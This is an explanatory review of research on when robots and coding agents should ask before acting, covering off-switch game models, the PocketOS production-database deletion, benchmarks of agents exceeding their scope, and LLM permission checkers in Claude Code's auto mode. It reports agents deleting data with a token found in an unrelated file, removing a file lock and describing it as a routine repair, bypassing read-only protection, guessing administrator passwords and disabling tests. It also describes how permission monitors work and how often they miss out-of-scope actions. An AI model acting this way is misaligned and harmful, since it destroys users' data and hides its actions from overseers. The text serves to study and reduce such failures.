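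Newer models don't necessarily ask for clarification more often. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a helper told a model which piece to place. Given images of the pieces, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 17% of turns, GPT-4.1 on 3.5% and the later GPT-5.5 on 6%. Nearly all the questions named the piece that the model might confuse with another. But the models' uncertainty only weakly predicted their mistakes. It was higher for a randomly chosen error than for a randomly chosen correct answer just 55% to 66% of the time.

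Training can reduce needless questions. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to score wrong actions below the conformal threshold whenever the right action was already in the prediction set. Before training, the model had to ask at every step. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps and the new method reduced it to 9.7%, with the same share of correct plans. With the new method, the robot completed half of its missions without asking a question, compared with 41% after ordinary training.

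*PACT* (2026) proposes a score that rewards accuracy and penalizes questions:

score = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks one question every two steps scores 0.60. One that never asks and is right 65% of the time scores higher, at 0.65, despite making three and a half times as many errors. An extra question improves the score only if it raises the chance of a correct step by more than the current score. A robot scoring 0.60 could therefore never gain by asking about a step it would guess right half the time, because the answer could raise its chance of being correct by at most 0.50. This scoring may suit a robot that fetches snacks, but the penalty for a question should be much smaller if a mistake could hurt someone.

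### What an answer is worth

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If people answered 10% of the kitchen robot's questions wrongly, the share of correct plans could fall from 87% to about 80%. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticizes this assumption and proposes questions that are easier to answer. When deciding whether to ask, a robot should also consider whether the answer is reliable enough to be useful.

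*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study when a robot would have no reason to disable its off switch. The robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person allow or stop it. Since the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, it benefits from letting the person decide whenever their decision is a good enough guide to U.

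Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. A perfect judge allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is harmful, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the judge makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

8(1 − e) − 6e = 8 − 14e

Asking is worth more than 2, the value of acting without asking, only if the judge's error rate, e, is below 6/14, or about 43%. If the judge decides by tossing a coin, the value of asking falls to 1, so the robot would do better to act without asking. If the judge approves every request, the value is 2, the same as not asking. If each question also lowers the value by 3 units, asking is better only when the judge is wrong less than about 21% of the time.

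The more certain the robot is, the more reliable the judge has to be:

| Chance that the action is good | Best value without asking | Value with a perfect judge | Judge's error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (switch off) | 5 | 25% |
| 75% | 0 (act or switch off) | 7.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 2 (act) | 8 | 43% |
| 95% | 8 (act) | 9.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 (act) | 9.9 | 3% |

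Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good estimate of what it should do, and the toddler is a very poor judge, so the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

People may judge more carefully when more is at stake. The researchers model this by letting the person allow an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person allows the good action 73% of the time and the harmful one only 5% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.6. If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

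Δ = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled)

Responsiveness is how steeply the chance of approval rises with U. The first term is the gain from the information in the person's decision, and the second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Too much confidence makes it hard to correct, and too little makes it defer too often to be effective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

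It is less clear how far a robot should trust its own judgement over the person's. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot with a good model of a fallible person's preferences can do better than one that obeys every order. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less often than it should. Adding irrelevant factors to the model makes the robot more obedient, which is the safer mistake.

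The off-switch game also treats the person's decision as the robot's only source of information. Pathak and Krishna's robot could consult its own sensors first. When an object had slipped from its grip, a classifier identified the cause 99% of the time from force readings, but only 55% of the time from camera images. Four of the six language models also diagnosed these failures better than the simple baseline when they received the force readings as text. Checking the sensors first may save an interruption, and it carried a penalty of half a unit, compared with 3 for a question.

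### When the person knows less than the robot

Even a careful person can make a bad decision without the right facts. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* with an AI assistant that is about to run code to delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely.

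| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without describing the code, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where running it is worth +2. The average value is then 1. If the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

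If the assistant can say which type of code it has, the person can approve exactly the two good combinations, which raises the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to a rational person without loss. But giving the person more information, or allowing only a limited exchange of messages, sometimes makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

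Their model assumes that the AI makes a single decision and can ask without penalty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps, and its AI learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when doing so is safe. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds separate penalties for the AI's question and for the person's effort to check the proposal. A person who lacks the AI's information may then spend effort checking a good proposal and still stop it.

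A robot's question should include any facts that could change the answer. If a robot asks "Shall I put this bowl in the microwave?", someone in the next room may say yes without knowing that it is holding the metal one.

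## Coding agents that guess what an instruction covers

An instruction to a coding agent can leave out something the agent needs to know. Suppose a developer types "clean up the old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent has to decide whether to delete or archive them, which ones count as old, and whether to touch the copies that colleagues share. A colleague would work this out from context or ask. A language model also uses context, but may reach different answers.

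An *out-of-scope action* is one that goes beyond what the user authorized. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful side effects, counts an outcome as unintended if the user didn't request it, a careful agent could have done the task without it, and it breaks a normal expectation of safety. A user may well want an agent to delete a program's temporary files, but not unrelated files in the same folder.

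*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one, called .env.old, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. Three of the four agents compared in the paper destroyed the password file. A test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have passed them all.

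### How one misreading becomes many commands

A coding agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the program that connects it to the computer. The model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model judges the task finished. The user's instruction may enter this loop only once. After that, the model chooses each command largely in response to the results of earlier ones, so the agent can treat a refusal as another obstacle to the goal it has guessed.

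Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, describe a simulated session in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra tried to edit a read-only file. When the edit failed, it tried to restore its write permission, but the system blocked the change. It then found a flag that locked the file, identified it as the cause of the block, removed it and made the edit. It worked for sixty more messages without relocking the file or mentioning that it had unlocked it. In its notes, it described each step as a routine repair, so a user who skimmed the log could easily have missed that it had removed a safeguard.

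### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-hire firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which its customers were using, along with the backups. The founder published an account the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, later published its own (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

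According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. This required a token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway. In a file unrelated to the task, the agent found a token that Crane had created for adding and removing web domains. It then deleted the volume, which held the production data, with a single command in nine seconds.

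On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway confirms the command and says the agent found the token on the user's machine. It also confirms that its API carried out such deletions immediately, with no undo, although users who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to reverse it. Crane wrote before anyone knew whether the data had survived. Railway later recovered it and says the customer has all of it back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery and notes that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement.

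The two accounts conflict on other points. Crane says every Railway token carries full authority, which customers can't limit. Railway says it offers narrower tokens and this one had the broadest access available, but concedes that its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane says the backups were in the same volume and were deleted with it, as Railway warned in its documentation. Railway says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that it also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Either way, PocketOS had no recent backup that it could restore by itself.

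Railway already knew that deletions by command could not be undone. Another customer had asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the command deletes volumes immediately and permanently, as the documentation said, and that the 48-hour window for undoing a deletion applied only to the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to deletions by command.

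When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can write a plausible explanation from the record of a session whether or not it describes the actual cause. The text does quote one of the agent's standing rules, which prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user requested them. The command that deleted the volume was not a git command, so a written prohibition can also leave unclear what it covers.

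*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the incident as a case of an underspecified instruction. Crane's post does not quote the instruction, so it is hard to tell how vague it was. Clearer wording might not have helped much, because nobody would read a routine staging task as permission to search for a key and delete storage. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent guessed.

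The previous year, a Replit agent had destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task, according to Qu and colleagues. Similar reports have continued with newer models. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and that backups saved only part of the data. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

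### Thirty-two wordings of the same task

Individual incidents don't show how often agents misjudge what an instruction covers. Ji and colleagues built UnderspecBench, a benchmark that measures how agents' behaviour changes as instructions become vaguer. It contains 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert, each based on a real incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour.

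Each task comes in 32 wordings, for 2,208 prompts in all. The wordings combine four levels of how clearly the instruction states the intended action, four levels of how precisely it identifies the target, and two levels of possible damage. The target descriptions range from a full name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects. The operation takes place either on a contained system or on a shared one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could reverse it. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording.

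The researchers ran five combinations of agent and model on every prompt. A program scored each run by comparing the state of the system before and after. It checked whether the agent changed the intended object, changed a wrong one, or did something broader or more destructive than the task required. An agent that reported success but deleted the wrong branch would therefore fail. A language model classified only the runs in which the agent took no action, labeling each one a question, a refusal or a plan. A person checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 85.

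According to the paper's abstract, the agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Those figures include only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

| Harness and model | Acted | Acted safely | Crossed a boundary | Crossings among runs with an action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
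| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek-v4 completed the most tasks safely and also crossed the most boundaries, because it acted so often. Compared with Haiku 4.5 in the same harness, it had 17 more safe completions and 18 more crossings per 100 runs. That is a net benefit only if a crossing does at least slightly less harm than a completed task does good. Even this comparison overstates DeepSeek-v4's advantage, because many of the runs in which Haiku 4.5 didn't act ended in a question, which the user could have answered to get the task done.

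How far a mistake spread depended on what the task involved. Agents exceeded the permitted scope in 14% to 38% of runs when the task concerned one bounded object, such as a branch or a stored file. They did so in 60% of runs when the task involved controlling deployment and traffic, and in 77% when it involved controlling infrastructure and monitoring. An edit to a shared routing or alerting rule can change the behaviour of the whole system even if the agent picks the right rule.

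### Ambiguity and the cost of being wrong

Vaguer wording made the agents act only slightly less often. The share of runs with an action fell from 72.3% to 58.5% as the intended action became less clear, and from 70.9% to 59.5% as the target became less clear. The share of actions that were safe fell much further, from 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly to 8.6% when the target was vaguest.

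By the threshold rule for acting, an action with an 8.6% chance of being right is worthwhile only if doing nothing is more than ten times as bad as doing the wrong thing. That might be true when a phone detects a possible car crash, but it is hardly ever true when a coding agent is deciding what to do with an old branch, because the agent can ask and wait for an answer.

The possible damage should matter just as much, because it sets the threshold for acting. Suppose a mistake on a test system is as bad as a missed command, and a mistake on a shared production system is ten times as bad. The threshold then rises from 50% to 91%. An agent that is 68% likely to be right should act on the test system and ask about the production system. In the experiment, raising the possible damage reduced the share of runs in which agents acted by only 1.5 percentage points, from 65.5% to 64.0%, and refusals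 rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 showed the clearest sign of caution, asking in 47% of the more dangerous runs and 42% of the others.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the agents react to what an instruction leaves out and hardly at all to how much damage a mistake could do. The figures fit this conclusion, with two reservations. The less clear versions of the intended action also hinted that the system was live, so part of the fall from 72.3% to 58.5% may have been caution about damage. And an agent that considers itself 95% likely to be right would act at either threshold, so overconfidence could look the same as indifference to harm. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents are often that overconfident about their results. An overconfident agent would need better estimates of its own accuracy, while an indifferent one would need to take the harm into account.

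The agents' questions followed the same pattern, becoming more frequent as the target became vaguer but not rising steadily as the intended action became vaguer. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 30% of runs when the intended action was clearest, 63% at the third level and 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent an easy question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means. A vague intended action or a dangerous setting doesn't point to any single missing fact.

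### Whether the results apply to real use

The agents in UnderspecBench ran with confirmation switched off, and Ji and colleagues say their figures don't predict how often incidents happen when people approve each step. But many developers switch confirmation off or approve almost everything. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. This isn't necessarily careless, since most requests may deserve approval, but if users approved 93% of requests regardless of content, confirmation would stop only 7% of the bad ones.

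Qu and colleagues found that the rate of out-of-scope actions differed greatly between harnesses. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, had such actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The rate was 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are more permissive. For a single model, Sonnet 4.6, it ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. These rates don't count unfinished tasks, so a harness that often stopped would score well even if it got little done, as GUARDIAN could by halting.

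Another objection is that the researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose. Only one wording in 32 is fully explicit, while real users may write more clearly or rely on earlier conversation that settles what they mean. The overall rates therefore depend on the mix of wordings. If nine instructions in ten named the target exactly and the tenth were as vague as the benchmark allows, the published figures imply that an agent would cross a boundary in about 26% of runs (23% with a named target and 54% with the vaguest instructions). That is still high, because a third of actions crossed a boundary even when the instruction named the target. Some of those actions may have been reasonable alternatives, since the scoring accepts only one safe action per task.

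Qu and colleagues tested agents on 500 scenarios in about 7,500 runs. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the user permitted. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of scenarios without the statement and in none with it. The published significance test implies that the 17.1% was 13 scenarios out of 76, so the true rate with the statement could still be as high as about 4%. Removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on every model they compared in this way. Adding a sentence about scope is therefore an easy and useful precaution. Tests that spell out the permitted scope will also make agents look safer than they are with ordinary users.

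### Newer models

UnderspecBench tested small or fairly old models. Lim and Neo tested three newer ones, Moonshot's Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session off partway through and had the model continue it for up to three more exchanges, while another language model played the user and supplied the results of commands. Starting from real sessions makes the setting realistic, although the tools are simulated.

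In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why the code was slow. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked why it had chosen a silent fallback, Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files, partly to make a change the user had never mentioned. These counts include edits to comments and notes, which a human checker did not regard as violations. The checker reviewed only ten sessions and upheld about 55% of the flags, after weighting. If this rate applied equally to all three models, about 17, 8 and 3 sessions, respectively, would contain violations.

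A second scenario resembled the PocketOS incident in that the user's credential failed and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100, although in some sessions they never came across it. In the third scenario, a file they needed to edit was read-only, and they got around the protection in 87 to 94 sessions. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did it, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. Most of the overreach was mild. On a scale from 1 to 10, the three models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about 70% of sessions scored 1.

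OpenAI reports a much larger improvement in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. An earlier incident involving the company Hugging Face prompted its test, which checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its intended scope. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The test also covers persistence at hard tasks rather than interpretation of vague instructions, so a model with a perfect score could still misread a vague request and delete the wrong branch.

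A model's results on one test may be a poor guide to its results on another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed (0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). A different model did worst in each of Lim and Neo's three scenarios. Researchers would need to rerun UnderspecBench's wordings on the newest models to learn whether those models take possible damage into account.

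### Getting agents to ask

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure does not work well by itself. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method, developed for general queries, uses one reward to teach the model to ask useful questions, based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A second reward teaches it when to ask, based on whether the query was ambiguous. *Asking What Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming. Its agent questions a simulated user before starting work, and its training favours questions that affect the result and that a typical user could answer.

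The harness also affects how often an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex harness as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues think this may be because Codex has a specific tool for asking the user. But the model crossed a boundary in about 32% of runs in both harnesses, and it completed the task safely in only 16% of runs in Codex, compared with 25% in OpenCode. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and unfinished plans more than wrong actions.

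A tool for requesting help worked better when the agent's environment was broken. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents solvable programming tasks and then broke something in the environment, for example by making the source files read-only. When only outside help could solve the problem, the agents nearly always found enough evidence to know it, but in about a third of runs they carried on until they ran out of steps. Some guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they had to pass. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that used up all their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests after the evidence was clear from 3.9% to 0.7%. With the tool, agents also handed off a few tasks they could have finished. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool.

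The number of needless questions depends on how common ambiguous instructions are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 instructions have a vague target, and that an agent asks about 80% of these and 10% of the clear ones. It asks 40 useful questions and 95 needless ones. If it would otherwise have acted, and been wrong as often as the agents in UnderspecBench were with the vaguest targets, the useful questions prevent about 37 wrong actions. The agent therefore asks between three and four questions for each wrong action prevented, which is worthwhile if the mistake would take an hour to fix. But people may stop reading the questions if most of them are needless.

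An agent would avoid most of the needless questions by asking only about actions that are broad or hard to reverse. If a tenth of the instructions call for such actions, and the mix of clear and vague instructions is the same among them, the agent asks 13 or 14 questions instead of 135. The agents in UnderspecBench scarcely distinguished dangerous actions from harmless ones, so the harness would have to make that distinction. Ji and colleagues propose that harnesses require confirmation for irreversible or broad operations, and that the operating system block the riskiest commands until someone outside the agent approves them. A separate model can also decide whether to give approval in the user's place.

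An agent's question can't warn a person about a fact the agent has got wrong. If the agent's later explanation was accurate, it believed it was deleting a staging volume. If it had asked "Shall I delete the staging volume to fix the credentials?", Crane could reasonably have said yes. Crane suggests that Railway show a warning naming the service that uses the volume. Railway's systems, unlike the agent, had a record of what the volume was for.

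## Automatic checks on whether the user authorized an action

Users of a coding agent that asks before every command soon start approving without reading, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code used to have two ways to avoid it. They could confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment that takes work to set up and maintain, or switch off the permission prompts. Anthropic introduced a third option, called auto mode, on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a separate language model, the *permission checker*, decides in the user's place whether the user authorized an action the agent proposes.

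The agent turns the user's request into a command, and the checker then interprets the same request to judge whether it authorizes that command. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Many people therefore rely on the checker without having chosen it.

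### What the checker sees

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files in the project folder without approval, because the user can review and reverse those edits with version control. The checker judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and any change outside the folder.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of the commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the checker to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. When the engineers put explanations and outputs back in, the checker got worse at catching out-of-scope actions. It missed the fewest of these when they gave it only the commands, but it also blocked actions the user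 had plainly asked for. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists one further input, the CLAUDE.md file in which developers write standing instructions for a project.

Without the outputs, the checker can't always determine what a command will affect. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up a job number, the checker receives the number but not the list it came from, so it can't determine whether the job belongs to the user or a colleague. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. Before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether any exists and passes the result to the checker. If the target's name came only from earlier output, the checker also blocks certain forced deletions until the agent writes out the exact path.

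The checker works in two stages. The first is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a one-word answer. If the answer is "block", a second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding. Smart speakers use a similar two-stage check for their wake word.

### How it reads consent

Under the checker's instructions, anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorize a mass deletion, and asking "can we fix this?" does not authorize a fix. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize one, but "force-push this branch" does. A few rules, such as the one against sending secrets outside the organization, hold even if the user asks for an exception.

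Users can also restrict the agent in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the checker blocks pushes until that person lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the reason for it no longer applies. However, Claude Code condenses old messages when a session gets long, which can remove the restriction.

After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user, so a false block usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

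The agent's two main mistakes in the PocketOS incident were searching for credentials and deleting a stored resource that it hadn't created and the user hadn't named. Anthropic's default rules now cover both. However, PocketOS was using Cursor, a different product, and a checker can fail to apply a written rule.

### Ten out-of-scope actions in ten thousand

In Anthropic's tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real out-of-scope actions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the out-of-scope ones.

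A 17% miss rate on 52 cases is about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%. If the true miss rate were 8%, only about one such test in 40 would produce nine or more misses. If it were 30%, nine or fewer would be equally unlikely. The 52 cases may also be easier than average, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes out-of-scope actions that nobody noticed.

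Suppose that one action in 1,000 is out of scope, so that 10,000 actions include 10 that the checker should block.

| Checker | Right blocks | Misses | False blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9 | 1 | 849 | 1% |
| Both stages | 8 | 2 | 40 | 17% |

Even with both stages, five out of six blocks are mistakes. As with the email detector, precision is low because out-of-scope actions are rare. But low precision matters less here, since the agent can usually recover from a false block without involving the user. The agent would reach twenty false blocks, enough to bring the prompts back, after about 5,000 actions with both stages but only about 235 with the first stage alone.

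The second stage prevents about 809 false blocks and lets about one more out-of-scope action through. It is worth having if letting such an action through is, on average, less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. If a false block wastes ten seconds, 780 of them waste a little over two hours. Most out-of-scope actions probably do less harm than that, but the loss of a production database does far more. For commands that could cause such a loss, it might be better to use the cautious first stage alone.

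### Compared with the people it replaces

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier figures. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

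The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Some of this decline may be because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Human approval would also have added little as a second safeguard. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

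Anthropic tested its own product in the months before making it the default. The setting was artificial because the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and had no code of their own to lose. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, so a tester or a checker could reject them without knowing what the user wanted. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the checker blocked in the same sessions.

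Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

People did much better in an independent study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused these seven 60% of the time. They saw only 18 prompts, each with a short description in plain language, such as an offer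 to buy a $25 airport lounge pass. Even so, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport.

For another 44 people, a language model screened the actions first. It referred all seven out-of-scope actions to the user, along with three legitimate ones. The users then approved the out-of-scope actions 46% of the time. So a checker that asks a person when in doubt can flag every out-of-scope action and still prevent only about half of them.

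### Tasks with an unstated boundary

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on tasks whose limits were much harder to see. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete code branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. A user might ask the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where several jobs have nearly identical names. An answer key defines which ones the user may change, based on the ticket, the owner and the part of the system.

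The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes. Auto mode let through 81% of the out-of-scope changes, including 51 edits to project files, which never go to the checker. Among the changes it did judge, the checker allowed 64 of 91 out-of-scope ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorized ones (32%).

The checker blocked 30% of the out-of-scope actions and 32% of the authorized ones, so a block in this test was no evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority. The checker did respond to danger, while the agents that Ji and colleagues later tested with UnderspecBench hardly did. When the tasks moved from a test system to a production system, the share of out-of-scope actions that auto mode blocked rose from 12% to 25%. The share of authorized actions it blocked also rose, from 9% to 35%, so it became more cautious but not more accurate.

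In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, OpenAI Codex's approved 93%, and Qwen Code's approved 80%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

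The team then gave the recorded actions to a stronger model from each company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134. Nine models tested under a common procedure missed between 29% and 87% of the out-of-scope actions. The setup that best separated authorized from out-of-scope actions still missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones and wrongly blocked 30% of the authorized ones.

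### Classifier error and missing information

A checker can fail because it misjudges the evidence, or because the evidence doesn't show whether the user authorized the action. Suppose Ana and Ben each write "delete the stale files for tickets 4800 to 4899". Ana means only her own files, while Ben means the whole team's. Both agents propose to delete the whole team's files. The checker sees the same request and the same command in both cases, so even a stronger model would have no basis for blocking Ana's agent and approving Ben's.

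Such a checker can choose only how often to block. If it blocks a share B of these actions, it blocks the same share of the authorized and the out-of-scope ones. Its miss rate is 1 − B and its false-block rate is B, so

miss rate + false-block rate = 100%

More caution lowers the first rate and raises the second by the same amount. A sum well below 100% means the checker can tell the two kinds of action apart. Auto mode's checker had a sum of 102% on the actions it judged in AmPermBench. The three products in the later test had sums of 91%, 103% and 111%, all close to the 100% expected from blocking at random.

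Yang and colleagues found the reason by looking for the rule that each out-of-scope action had broken. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier output. They then added to each request one sentence stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the test area that belong to the user and to a particular component. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again.

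| Product | Misses, original request | False blocks | Sum | Misses, limits stated | False blocks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 91% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 103% | 20–26% | 3% | 23–29% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 111% | 20% | 2% | 22% |

Both kinds of error fell for every product, which a change in caution alone could not achieve. The exact figures are less certain. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16. With the limits stated, it missed 2 out of 24 (8%), which is consistent with a true rate as high as 27%.

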